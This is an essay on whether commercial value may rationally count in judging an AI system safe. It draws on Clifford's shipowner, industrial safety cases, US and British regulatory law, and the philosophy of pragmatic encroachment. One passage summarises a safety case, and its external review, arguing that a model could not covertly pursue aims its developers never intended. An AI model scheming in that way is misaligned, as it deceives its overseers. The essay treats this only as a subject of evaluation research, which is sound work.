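# Whether commercial value may count in judging an AI system safe

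## Safety findings, release decisions and the shipowner's mistake

The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly judge for themselves whether a new system is safe enough to release, and they profit when they conclude that it is. This raises the question, for both epistemology and AI governance, of whether a system's usefulness or the income it will bring can rationally count in judging its safety. The answer affects how independent of the business the people who make that judgement should be.

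The best-known philosophical example of the problem comes from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), in which the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knew that the ship was old, not very well built, and often in need of repair. People had suggested to him that it might not be seaworthy, which made him unhappy because a thorough overhaul would cost a great deal. He talked himself out of his doubts instead of having the ship overhauled. He reminded himself that it had survived many voyages and storms, trusted Providence to look after the families on board, and stopped suspecting builders and contractors of dishonesty. By the time the ship left, he sincerely believed that it was safe. It sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance.

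### What the shipowner did wrong

Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. He accepts that the owner was sincere, but argues that sincerity is no excuse because the owner "had no right to believe" on the evidence he had. The owner had reached his conviction by stifling his doubts instead of investigating patiently. If the ship had been sound and had made this voyage and many others safely, Clifford says that would lessen the owner's guilt "not one jot", because he would only have escaped being found out. Whether he had a right to the belief depended on how he got it, and that was settled before the ship left harbour. By the same reasoning, a year of trouble-free use does not show that the people who cleared an AI system had good grounds for clearing it.

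A list of the shipowner's reasons for thinking the ship is sound would not include the cost of the overhaul. He relies on her record at sea, which is real evidence, though weak evidence about an ageing hull. But the cost gives him a motive to dwell on her past voyages and not examine the timbers.

People can also commit this fault without a financial motive. Clifford describes a group of agitators who, out of prejudice and passion, publicly accuse members of a religious minority of stealing children, when a fair inquiry would easily have cleared them. He judges the agitators as he judges the shipowner, and again says the verdict would stand even if the accusations had turned out to be true.

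Clifford then considers the objection that only the owner's action was wrong, not his belief, since he could have been certain of his ship and still have had her examined before trusting lives to her. Clifford agrees that a man who is certain still chooses what to do, and that his certainty does not excuse him from investigating. But he argues that the belief also does harm, because nobody who holds a strong belief on one side, or even wishes to hold one, can investigate as fairly and completely as a person in real doubt. An owner who hopes to hear that the ship is sound may pick a lenient surveyor or call off the survey early.

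Clifford does not say how thorough a survey would have been enough. His general rule is that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe on insufficient evidence, but the rule does not specify how much evidence is sufficient. Engineers who certify reactors and aircraft have to decide that.

### What a safety case is

Their answer, in many industries, is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators there moved from checking compliance with fixed rules to setting goals and leaving the operators, who knew the plant best, to show how they had met them. Offshore oil and gas followed after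 the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after accidents of their own. The arrangement is awkward because the party that knows the most also wants approval.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first systematic proposals for extending the safety case method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. In their account, a safety case has four parts.

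- **Scope** fixes the system, its safeguards, who may use it, and how long the argument holds. Developers have a commercial interest in a wide scope, and the authors think that society shares it, so far as anyone can assure safety across that scope.
- **Objectives** define "safe enough". In the authors' sample, a system fails if it has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
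- **Arguments** break the objective into smaller claims which together imply it. The simplest kind is an inability argument: the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Other kinds rest on safeguards that would stop it, or on grounds for trusting how it behaves.
- **Evidence** supports the smaller claims, and includes test results, expert judgement and records of how the company works.

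The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not. The shipowner instead assumed that his ship was safe, because he thought it pointless to suppose that a ship with her record would fail to come home.

The developer writes the safety case, and a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it. Senior management, the board or, in some industries, a regulator then makes the "go/no-go" decision. The regulator may also review the case. For a company acting on its own, Buhl and colleagues suggest that one team write the case, another review it, and leadership decide. They consider a capable reviewer essential, because experience elsewhere shows that errors and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) can otherwise undermine the case. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that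 safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do.

In the best-known failure of a safety case, the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues recount that the review that followed drew attention to the risk of safety cases becoming a bureaucratic exercise. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) fear something similar for AI. Aerospace engineers build the safety argument from the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Work on frontier AI has concentrated on deployment, so the typical safety case is a justification written when the system already exists and is about to be released.

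In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that a few developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use safety cases for partial or specific risks. They call the methods nascent. They also leave open whether safety cases suit such a fast-moving technology, since a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of and may give false comfort about them. Some rules, including the European Commission's, now require developers to state their reasons for going ahead with deployment. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a firm that builds a product on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers do not currently supply.

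Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers never intended, because it lacked either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation needed to do so. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clarity but found that it did not define "severe harm". They also could not establish whether it had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini or was only research. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. The reviewers attributed such gaps more to the state of the field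 than to one company.

### Three questions behind one sentence

That split verdict shows why it helps to distinguish the meanings of "safe to deploy." People use the phrase to answer three different questions, often without saying which.

One question is how probable harm is. An honest answer is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. For example, an assessor might have a credence of 0.98 that a system will cause no catastrophe in its first year. The assessor should revise this number as evidence comes in.

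Another question is how much evidence is enough. An evidential threshold is the credence in safety that an assessor must reach before treating the system as safe. Suppose two assessors both have a credence of 0.98, but one requires 0.95 and the other 0.999. The first will call the system safe and the second will refuse, even though they agree about how the system is likely to behave. More testing may eventually bring them to the same verdict, but they cannot learn from test results which threshold was right. People disagree about whether the benefits of release may count in setting the threshold.

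The remaining question is whether to release the system, and the options include releasing it to everyone, releasing it to a few vetted customers, waiting, and keeping it in-house. Ziosi and colleagues take a sequence from general risk management in which analysts estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, someone compares the estimate with criteria fixed beforehand, and only then does a deployment decision follow. In their work on understanding, Barrett and colleagues likewise ask a decision-maker to show that they grasp the safety justification and, separately, the decision.

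Probability and sufficiency are easy to confuse when the objective is itself a probability, as in the sample from Buhl and colleagues. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a safety case is correct and that the yearly chance of disaster is therefore below one in ten million. Suppose also that if the case is mistaken, the chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then roughly

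0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

or one in ten thousand, which is a thousand times worse than the objective allows. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A safety case that reports a tiny risk, and is silent on how confident anyone should be in the report, has left out the larger number.

A real release shows how the three questions can be confused. In September 2026 Anthropic released an AI model called Claude Fable 5.1. According to the accompanying *System Card* (2026), which reports Anthropic's test results, the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company held this judgement "with some uncertainty", and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. A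 manager might sum this up as "the model is safe to deploy". She may mean that the model probably cannot replace a rare expert, which further tests could refute. She may mean that the company has tested enough and can accept the remaining doubt. Or she may mean that the company should release the model with those safeguards. A colleague could agree that the model probably falls short of the experts and still want more tests, or could be satisfied with the tests and still oppose the release.

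Safety findings and release decisions can also change independently. In its documentation for the same model, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and the release went ahead. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that three months later the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. The pause covers a whole class of models, and a company can make such a decision without having found any one of them dangerous.

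The distinction also clarifies what the shipowner did wrong. Clifford's owner let the cost of a refit influence his estimate of the danger, so when he decided whether to send the ship, there seemed to be no danger to weigh against the cost. A more candid owner might estimate a one in ten chance of sinking and send the ship anyway because the refit is too expensive. He may be the worse man, but his belief could be well founded, and the complaint against him concerns only what he did.

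### Where commercial value can enter

Commercial value here means what a developer and its investors gain from deployment, as distinct from social benefit, which is what everyone gains. It can enter a judgement of safety in several ways. The definition of "safe" may already include it, if a standard calls a product safe when its benefits outweigh its risks. It may be a direct reason to believe a system is safe, if the benefits of holding a belief can count as reasons for it. Larger gains from release may reduce the amount of evidence required. Commercial success may count as evidence of safety, if customers tend to abandon systems that behave badly. Competition brings commercial value in when a developer considers only how much risk its system adds to the risk from rival products. Commercial value may also influence the people who judge, as it did the shipowner, when their own money depends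 on the answer.

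## Where the definition of "safe" already includes benefit

Engineers call a system safe if its risk is acceptable, even if some risk remains. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the usual definition in system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with harm from whole systems. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. To apply the definition, someone has to estimate the risk and someone has to set a limit on acceptable risk. That limit is separate from the evidential threshold, which is how sure an assessor must be that the system stays within the limit.

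Laws differ on whether benefits may help set the limit. US medical device law counts them, while US air quality law forbids regulators to consider the cost of cleaner air. In British safety regulation and US nuclear law, the answer depends on how much protection people already have.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether a medical device is safe by comparing its benefits to patients with its risks, because requiring devices to be harmless would rule out implants such as heart valves. Under section 860.7 of its regulations (FDA, 2012), there is reasonable assurance of safety when "the probable benefits to health from use of the device" outweigh any probable risks. The evidence must also show that the device poses no "unreasonable risk of illness or injury". The agency separately requires proof that the device works, so a manufacturer has to show a benefit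 before anyone weighs it against the risks.

Under this definition, oddly, a device can stop counting as safe even though its risks have not changed. Suppose an implant gives one patient in 200 a fatal infection, but one in ten would die without it. Regulators might well find the implant safe. If a drug later does the same job without the infections, they might refuse a new implant of the same design. The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), a guide for its reviewers and for manufacturers, allows that the right balance of benefit and risk for a type of device may shift once it is no longer the first of its kind or the only treatment available.

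When FDA reviewers assess a medical device's benefits, they consider how large a benefit is, how likely a patient is to get it and how long it lasts. Their examples include a lower chance of death, relief from symptoms and a better quality of life. For a diagnostic test, they may also count its value to public health, such as stopping the spread of a disease. They generally disregard theoretical benefits that no valid scientific evidence supports. The manufacturer's income is not among the benefits listed, so sales do not make a device safer in the FDA's sense.

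An AI developer that wanted to use this definition would likewise need evidence of benefits as well as risks, and it could not count its own revenue as a benefit. More often than with implants, the people at risk would not be the ones who hope to benefit. A patient who takes the risk of an implant usually hopes to gain from it, whereas the victims of a weapon built with a model's help may never have used the model.

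### Air quality

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air pollution limits that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". When the EPA tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles in 1997, trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued, arguing among other things that it should have considered the cost of compliance.

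The Supreme Court ruled against them on that point in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, explained that Congress had told the agency to find the highest concentration of a pollutant that public health can tolerate, lower it to leave a margin of safety, and set the limit there. The agency may not consider the cost of meeting the limit when setting it.

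The challengers had a good argument that a very strict limit could itself harm health, because it might close whole industries and impoverish the people who depend on them, and poverty also makes people ill. Scalia called this "unquestionably true". But Congress had also known this and dealt with it elsewhere in the Act, for instance by letting the agency extend deadlines for plants whose operation was essential to public health or welfare. States may also consider cost when they decide which polluters must cut their emissions and by how much. Scalia thought it implausible that Congress had also meant cost to count in setting the health standard without saying so, partly because cost had so much potential to cancel out the findings about direct effects on health.

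This arrangement is harder to carry out for ozone and fine particles, because they may do some harm at any concentration above zero. Health evidence can show how much harm each level would cause, but not how much is too much. The lower court had complained that the agency never explained how it drew that line. The Supreme Court replied that Congress may leave such judgements of degree to an agency, provided the limit is neither lower nor higher than necessary. The agency must still decide how much remaining harm is compatible with protecting public health.

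The challengers suspected that the agency was secretly considering cost. Scalia answered in a footnote that proof of this would be a reason to strike down the limits, but not to change the law. Such suspicion is natural when a regulator must choose a limit above zero and may not mention cost. A developer that said revenue played no part in its safety standard would invite the same suspicion, and outsiders would find the claim hard to check.

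### Two tiers of protection

British regulators consider an activity's benefits when judging some risks but not others. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, set out its approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity. Below that level, it requires firms to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that a firm must take a further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. When a risk is already very small, regulators do not normally ask for more precautions.

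According to Ziosi and colleagues, the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If a plant's risk is between these limits, at one in 100,000, the electricity it supplies helps to explain why the public tolerates it, and the cost of a new cooling system may decide whether the operator has to install one. If the risk were one in 1,000, the operator could not justify it by the number of homes the plant supplied.

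These figures are judgments about how much risk is tolerable, not facts of engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call the tolerability of risk a social and political matter, which involves asking who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. They trace the British approach to a public inquiry into nuclear safety. They also observe that benefit does not fully explain which risks people tolerate. Death by car seems more tolerable to the public than death by plane or train, and people have judged deaths caused by self-driving cars to be a hundred times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers.

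American nuclear law also has two tiers, divided by a legal phrase rather than a number. Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In 1985 the Commission adopted a rule that it would generally order upgrades to already licensed reactors only if the gain in safety was substantial and justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Commission could never consider cost when deciding on upgrades.

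In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted neither side's view. It held that the Commission must determine what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant, regardless of cost. If the Commission wants more safety than that, it may weigh the cost and even require a strict cost-benefit analysis.

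The Commission had proposed a compromise: no plant could avoid an existing standard of adequate protection by claiming it couldn't afford to comply, but the Commission would consider costs when deciding whether to tighten the standard. The judges also rejected this, because costs would then influence a standard that was supposed to exclude them, and they struck down the rule. Two years later the same court upheld a clearer version, according to ELR's case summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

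The D.C. Circuit relied on a 1973 decision about the Maine Yankee power plant to interpret "adequate protection". Parties to that case wanted regulators to balance the plant's risks against its benefits. The regulators answered that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed", and no more dangerous because people could manage without it.

That answer combines two claims. The first is that the need for a plant does not change how dangerous it is, which is true in any country. The second is that regulators are not allowed to accept a larger risk from a plant because people need it. That rule depends on the statute, and Congress could have written a different one, as it did for medical devices. Stephen Williams, one of the three judges in the 1987 case, declined to join the court's long discussion of adequate protection because the parties did not disagree about it.

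Money already spent raised a similar problem. In 1961 labour unions told the Supreme Court that regulators would find it hard to refuse an operating licence to a company that had just spent a fortune building a reactor. The Court replied that the company was building at its own risk, and that the regulators had no authority to consider the investment when judging safety. That answer was reassuring about the law, but it didn't address the unions' worry about what officials would do under pressure. An AI developer faces the same pressure when it runs its final tests on a model it has already paid to train.

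The theory of adequate protection also has a gap. The D.C. Circuit accepted that adequate protection leaves some risk, and quoted the Supreme Court's earlier remark that few people would call driving a car unsafe, although it can kill them. But people accept the risk of driving partly because they want to get somewhere. It is hard to see how anyone could decide that a risk is small enough without some idea of what the activity is for. Congress had already decided in 1954 that it wanted private companies to develop atomic power. Regulators could leave benefit out of their findings on each plant because Congress had considered it for the industry as a whole.

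### What AI rules let a developer weigh

The rules for frontier AI are newer and leave more to the companies. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code includes risk acceptance criteria, which are tests fixed in advance for deciding whether a risk is tolerable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers must also leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after testing, the tests missed some of its capabilities, or users get round its safeguards. If safeguards don't make the risk acceptable, the developer should add more, halt deployment or withdraw the model.

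Under this arrangement, as in the upper tier of the British and nuclear systems, an unacceptable risk stops the release. But the Code has each developer write and justify its own criteria, whereas in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. A company could therefore let expected benefits influence its criteria, then apply them to each model without mentioning benefits again. That is close to the compromise that the American judges refused in 1987.

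Many of these lines measure what a model can do rather than the risk it poses. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Crossing a threshold triggers a safeguard or a stop. But the same capability can pose different risks depending on who has access to the model and what other defences exist, so a reader cannot tell from the threshold how many deaths a company considers tolerable. Developers also often leave out the safety margin. Some openly weigh benefits in their release rules, which a later section examines.

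California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives the largest developers even more freedom over the limit. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. It does not specify a probability that would make release unlawful, and a developer may weigh benefits when it writes its framework. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and fits none of the three older models.

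New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often judge whether a risk is reasonable by comparing it with the burden of avoiding it, so developers could probably have argued that a model's usefulness made its risk reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended Act drops the ban and, like California's law, relies on published frameworks. It too leaves the developer to decide how much benefit should count.

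### The charge that developers are loosening the limits

Governments have mostly not said how much risk from AI is tolerable, so companies have given their own answers, and critics suspect those answers serve the companies' interests. Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, make this argument about military and other critical uses in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China and speculation about human extinction to justify faster adoption with weaker safety requirements. A strategic benefit to the country then plays the role that benefit to the patient plays in the FDA's test, but nobody has to prove it to the FDA's standard.

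Khlaaf and West's main historical source is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr also lived through an arms race, and he supported using atomic bombs against Japan. Yet he proposed that the risk from nuclear power should be no higher than the risks people normally accept in daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and society's decision-makers should choose how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West think AI developers have taken over both jobs.

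They add that the strategic argument may be self-defeating. Armed forces that install unreliable models to stay ahead of China may give it new weaknesses to exploit, so a general who accepts a higher risk of failure for the sake of national security may end up with less security too.

The argument is stronger on who decides than on whether anyone has loosened a limit. Khlaaf and West say that governments have never agreed on risk limits for AI, so there was no earlier AI limit to weaken. Their comparison with the standards for nuclear plants and defence equipment works well for a model that helps select military targets, since the armed forces already have rules for equipment that can kill by mistake. It is less clear what those rules imply for a general-purpose chatbot, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

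Defenders of more permissive limits can reply that demanding zero risk would forbid almost every useful technology. British regulators also reject that demand. When HSE launched its 2001 document, Bill Callaghan, chair of the Health and Safety Commission, said that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated", according to EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*. He wanted society to secure the benefits of work while controlling the risks properly.

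But this reply does not answer Khlaaf and West, who are not asking for zero risk. They want society to agree on a trade-off between risks and benefits before anyone measures an AI system against it. Even the American judges who kept cost out of judgments about nuclear safety allowed some risk to remain. Khlaaf and West object to companies choosing a trade-off they stand to gain from, and to unsubstantiated claims of strategic benefit. A defender would have to show that the benefits are real, or that companies should be the ones to weigh them.

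### What the definition can and cannot settle

The three kinds of standard set the limit on risk differently, but none of them lets benefit change the estimate of risk. Suppose assessors estimate that a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, and then learn that it will also speed up the search for new medicines. The estimate stays at one in 10,000 under all three. Under a rule like the FDA's, the benefit could still lead the assessors to judge the model safe when they would otherwise have judged it unsafe. A rule like the one for air quality would not allow that, and a two-tier rule would allow it only if one in 10,000 was below the level that no benefit can excuse.

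Some benefits are themselves reductions in harm. A model that finds flaws in hospital software may prevent some cyberattacks while making others easier, and its overall effect on risk depends on both. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from established risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk may be acceptable if an equal or larger reduction in risk elsewhere makes up for it. If there is evidence for the prevented attacks, an assessor can count them as part of the model's effect on safety, but not the subscription fees the hospitals pay.

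Commercial success can also affect the size of the risk, usually by increasing it, because wider use gives a model more chances to do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. If two products are otherwise alike, a company that expects a hundred million customers should expect more accidents than one that expects a thousand.

The developer's own financial interests count in fewer situations under these standards than social benefit does. Under ALARP, and in the second tier of nuclear law, a firm may argue that a further precaution costs too much for the safety it would add, but it may not use that argument to justify falling below the basic level of protection. Where benefit is part of the definition, as it is for medical devices, the public cannot tell from the word "safe" alone whether a product is nearly harmless or is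 dangerous but worth having. Anyone who uses such a definition in a safety case should therefore state the estimated risk separately from the limit, and disclose who chose the limit and which benefits they counted.

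## Whether benefits can justify believing that a system is safe

A law can let benefits affect how much risk is acceptable without letting them affect the estimate of the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether benefits can also affect what a person may believe about the risk. Some think the benefits of holding a belief are themselves a reason to hold it. Others think benefits and harms affect how much evidence a belief needs. A more modest view is that benefits can justify treating a statement as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. These views would permit quite different statements in a safety assessment.

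### Money for a belief

Richard Foley gives the example of someone offering you a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat. The offer gives you an excellent reason to want the belief, and perhaps to try to acquire it through hypnosis, but it isn't evidence that the earth is flat. Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence can be a reason to believe something, call the money the wrong kind of reason. Pragmatists, including Foley, hold that the benefits of a belief can be real reasons for it, even if people find it hard to form beliefs for such reasons.

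Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, argues against Foley from the way people make up their minds. When you ask yourself whether to believe that it is snowing, you look outside. You decide whether to believe it by working out whether it is snowing, and philosophers call this feature of deliberation transparency. Shah adds the general principle that a consideration is a reason for you to believe something only if it could move you to believe it when you deliberate. Money cannot do that, so it is not a reason for belief. Foley could accept that people deliberate this way but reject the principle. Shah replies that transparency would then lack a good explanation. His own explanation is that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct only if it is true.

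Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, reaches the same conclusion by asking what would make someone give up a belief. He imagines an agnostic who decides that believing in God is a good bet, immerses herself in religious life and eventually believes. A despot then seizes power and starts persecuting believers. Her belief has become a liability, but she doesn't lose it, so it was never based on its benefits. Similarly, if a large customer cancels its contract the day after an engineer concludes that a model is safe, that should not change her opinion of the model.

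Money can still change what a perfectly rational person believes by changing what she does. In an example Kelly borrows from Richard Feldman, a person who is offered money to believe that his office lights are on can switch them on. Likewise, an AI developer that would profit from believing its model is safe can make the model safer.

Kelly also describes a less welcome method, in which a person investigates further only where the evidence is currently against what she wants to believe. Each belief would fit her evidence at every moment, but her beliefs as a whole would drift towards the ones she wanted. A company could do this by ordering more tests after bad results and stopping after good ones. Evidentialism does not forbid this, because it covers only what to believe on the evidence one has. Readers of a safety report therefore need to know how the company chose its tests.

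Pragmatists think that the evidentialist arguments would also rule out reasons that are clearly good. *Against the New Evidentialists* (Rinard 2015) gives the example of wearing wool socks in the snow because they are warm. Thinking about warmth leads a person to open a drawer, but she still has to put the socks on. If her feet later get too hot, she goes on wearing the socks until she changes them. Warmth therefore fails both Shah's test and Kelly's, although it was plainly a reason to wear the socks.

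Rinard thinks that only practical considerations, including moral ones, are reasons for belief. She describes a patient whose chance of surviving an illness is about 20 per cent if he believes he will survive and 5 per cent if he does not. She considers this difference a good reason for him to believe he will survive. She thinks evidence usually matters too, because true beliefs are usually useful. For example, someone looking for a friend's white Toyota at an airport will find it more easily if he is right about its colour. She concedes that neither side has an argument that should convert the other.

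This dispute matters less for AI safety than one might expect. The patient's belief helps him recover, but believing that a model is safe does not make it safer, and may make it more dangerous if people relax their precautions. Also, the income comes from releasing the model, so an assessor's belief helps produce it only if the company will not release the model without that belief.

Even then, a pragmatist needs evidence. In *No Exception for Belief* (2017), Rinard argues that beliefs face the same test of rationality as actions, so if wearing a raincoat is rational when it maximises expected value, holding a belief is too. To calculate the expected value of a belief that leads to release, an assessor needs a probability that the model will do harm. She can't take it from the belief she is still deciding whether to hold, and if she chose it for its benefits, she would need another probability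 to calculate those benefits. At some point she has to estimate a probability from the evidence, and she can publish that estimate whatever she decides to believe.

### William James and the forced choice

The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people may follow their hopes on a question that evidence cannot settle, provided the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both answers are real possibilities for the person choosing, and forced if that person cannot avoid it. It is momentous only if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are significant and the decision is irreversible. James thought that religious faith could meet these conditions, because a person who waits for proof misses the benefits of faith just as one who rejects it does.

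Launching a model is usually a live option and may be a momentous one, but it is rarely forced, because the company can run more tests, release the model to a few customers or wait. More testing is also likely to settle at least part of the question of whether the model is safe.

A developer could object, in James's spirit, that waiting can also do harm. A rival may take the market, and patients may die who would have lived if the model had helped to find a drug sooner. These are good reasons to consider an earlier release, but someone who is forced to decide whether to act usually doesn't have to believe that the model is safe. If a model could help to design a vaccine in an epidemic that leaves no time for testing, health officials must decide whether to use it, and they may use it while thinking that it has a one in ten chance of causing serious trouble. James's religious believer, by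 contrast, could not get the benefits of faith without believing. James also defended only a right to believe at one's own risk, and a company that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk.

James is commonly read as saying that the benefits of a belief count as a reason to hold it only when the evidence is inconclusive. Rinard finds this restriction ad hoc. If she is right, the benefits of believing that a model is safe still count as a reason to believe it when there is strong evidence of danger, though other reasons may outweigh them.

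### When more is at stake

Many philosophers who reject payment as a reason for belief still think that practical matters affect whether a belief is justified, a view called pragmatic encroachment. *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment* (Schroeder 2017) gives two versions of the standard example. Hannah and her wife drive to the bank on a Friday to deposit their pay and see long queues. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago, and says that they can come back tomorrow. In the first version, they have no bills to pay. In the second, their mortgage payment is due on Sunday and they are close to losing their home. Her evidence is the same in both, but many people judge that her belief that the bank will be open tomorrow is justified only in the first, where little depends on it.

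Fantl and McGrath (2012), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, support that judgement with an argument about how reasons work. In their example, you are in bed at one in the morning after making big changes to a paper that you need the next day and that your career depends on. You have software that backs up your work at that hour. If you may rely on the claim that the file is backed up, you may infer that it will be there in the morning and that getting up to check is a waste of time, which gives you a reason to stay in bed. Each step seems hard to reject. Yet backup software sometimes fails, and with your career at stake you should get up and check. Fantl and McGrath conclude that unless reasons must be certain, whether you may rely on a claim depends partly on what you stand to gain or lose by acting on it.

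Their general principle, as Gao reports it in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*, is that if you are justified in believing something, you have enough support for it to justify acting on it, whatever the action. A belief too weakly supported to act on is therefore unjustified.

This principle can work in a developer's favour. Suppose that releasing a safe model brings a benefit B, releasing an unsafe one does harm H, and keeping the model in-house does neither. An assessor whose credence in safety is *c* should favour release when

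*c* × B > (1 − *c*) × H, or in other words when *c* > H / (B + H).

If the benefit B is 1 and the harm H is 99, the credence needed is 0.99. An assessor with a credence of 0.98 should not act as if the model is safe, so by the principle she is not justified in believing that it is. If the harm rises to 999, she needs 0.999. But if the harm stays at 99 and the benefit rises to 11, she needs only 0.9, so the principle no longer rules out her belief that the model is safe, even though her evidence has not changed. The principle alone does not establish that her belief is justified, but Biebel (2023), in *Pragmatic encroachment and justified group belief*, endorses a two-way version on which evidence good enough for action is also good enough for belief.

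A new medicine and a larger profit count equally in the arithmetic if whoever sets the values considers them worth the same. The standard cases, such as Hannah's mortgage, depend on the believer's own interests, so pragmatic encroachment does not by itself rule out counting commercial value.

The result changes if the company can first run another test that would reliably catch an unsafe model. If the model is safe, the delay would forfeit a benefit of D, so releasing now is better than testing first only when *c* is greater than H / (D + H). The total benefit is no longer in the formula because the company can collect most of it later. With a harm of 99 and a delay that forfeits 1, *c* must again exceed 0.99, even if the launch is worth 11. Gao reports a similar pattern in the philosophical literature, where time pressure tends to lower the standard for justified belief, while the prospect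 of getting better evidence soon can make it reasonable to withhold judgement. A developer who appeals to encroachment should therefore show what it would lose by waiting, rather than the total value of the product.

### Why credence should stay put

Most defenders of encroachment apply it to belief, which a person either has or lacks, and not to credence, or degree of confidence. Schroeder supports this restriction with a Dutch book argument, which shows that someone would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

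Suppose an assessor's credence that a model is safe is 0.90, and she lets it rise to 0.95 because the launch has become more lucrative. Before the change, she would pay 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the model is unsafe. After it, she would pay 95 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the model is safe. If she buys both, she spends $1.05 and gets back exactly one dollar, so she loses five cents whether or not the model is safe.

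She also does not need to adjust her credence for the stakes. The calculation above already includes B and H in working out whether she should favour release, so she would count them twice if she let them change *c*.

Gao reports that the philosophers Zoë Johnson King and Boris Babic allow an exception for people with no specific information, who may let practical factors help them choose a starting credence and then rely on evidence. This could matter for AI catastrophes, because there may be little evidence to correct a poor starting credence. An assessor who uses practical factors this way should disclose it and show how much the final figure depends on it.

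### Objections to encroachment

Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne have argued against the idea that rewards could produce knowledge. Suppose Hannah's home is at risk, and she learns that queueing at the bank on Friday would make her miss her child's birthday party. If missing the party is bad enough, coming back on Saturday may become the better choice. But it seems bizarre to conclude that she now knows the bank will be open on Saturday.

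Anderson and Hawthorne also ask what "stakes" means. On one natural definition, the stakes of a decision are the largest regret it could lead to. In the release example, the stakes are 99 whether the benefit is 1 or 11, because the worst mistake is to release an unsafe model. But raising the benefit from 1 to 11 lowers the credence in safety needed for release from 0.99 to 0.9. The size of the stakes therefore does not determine when a belief is strong enough to act on.

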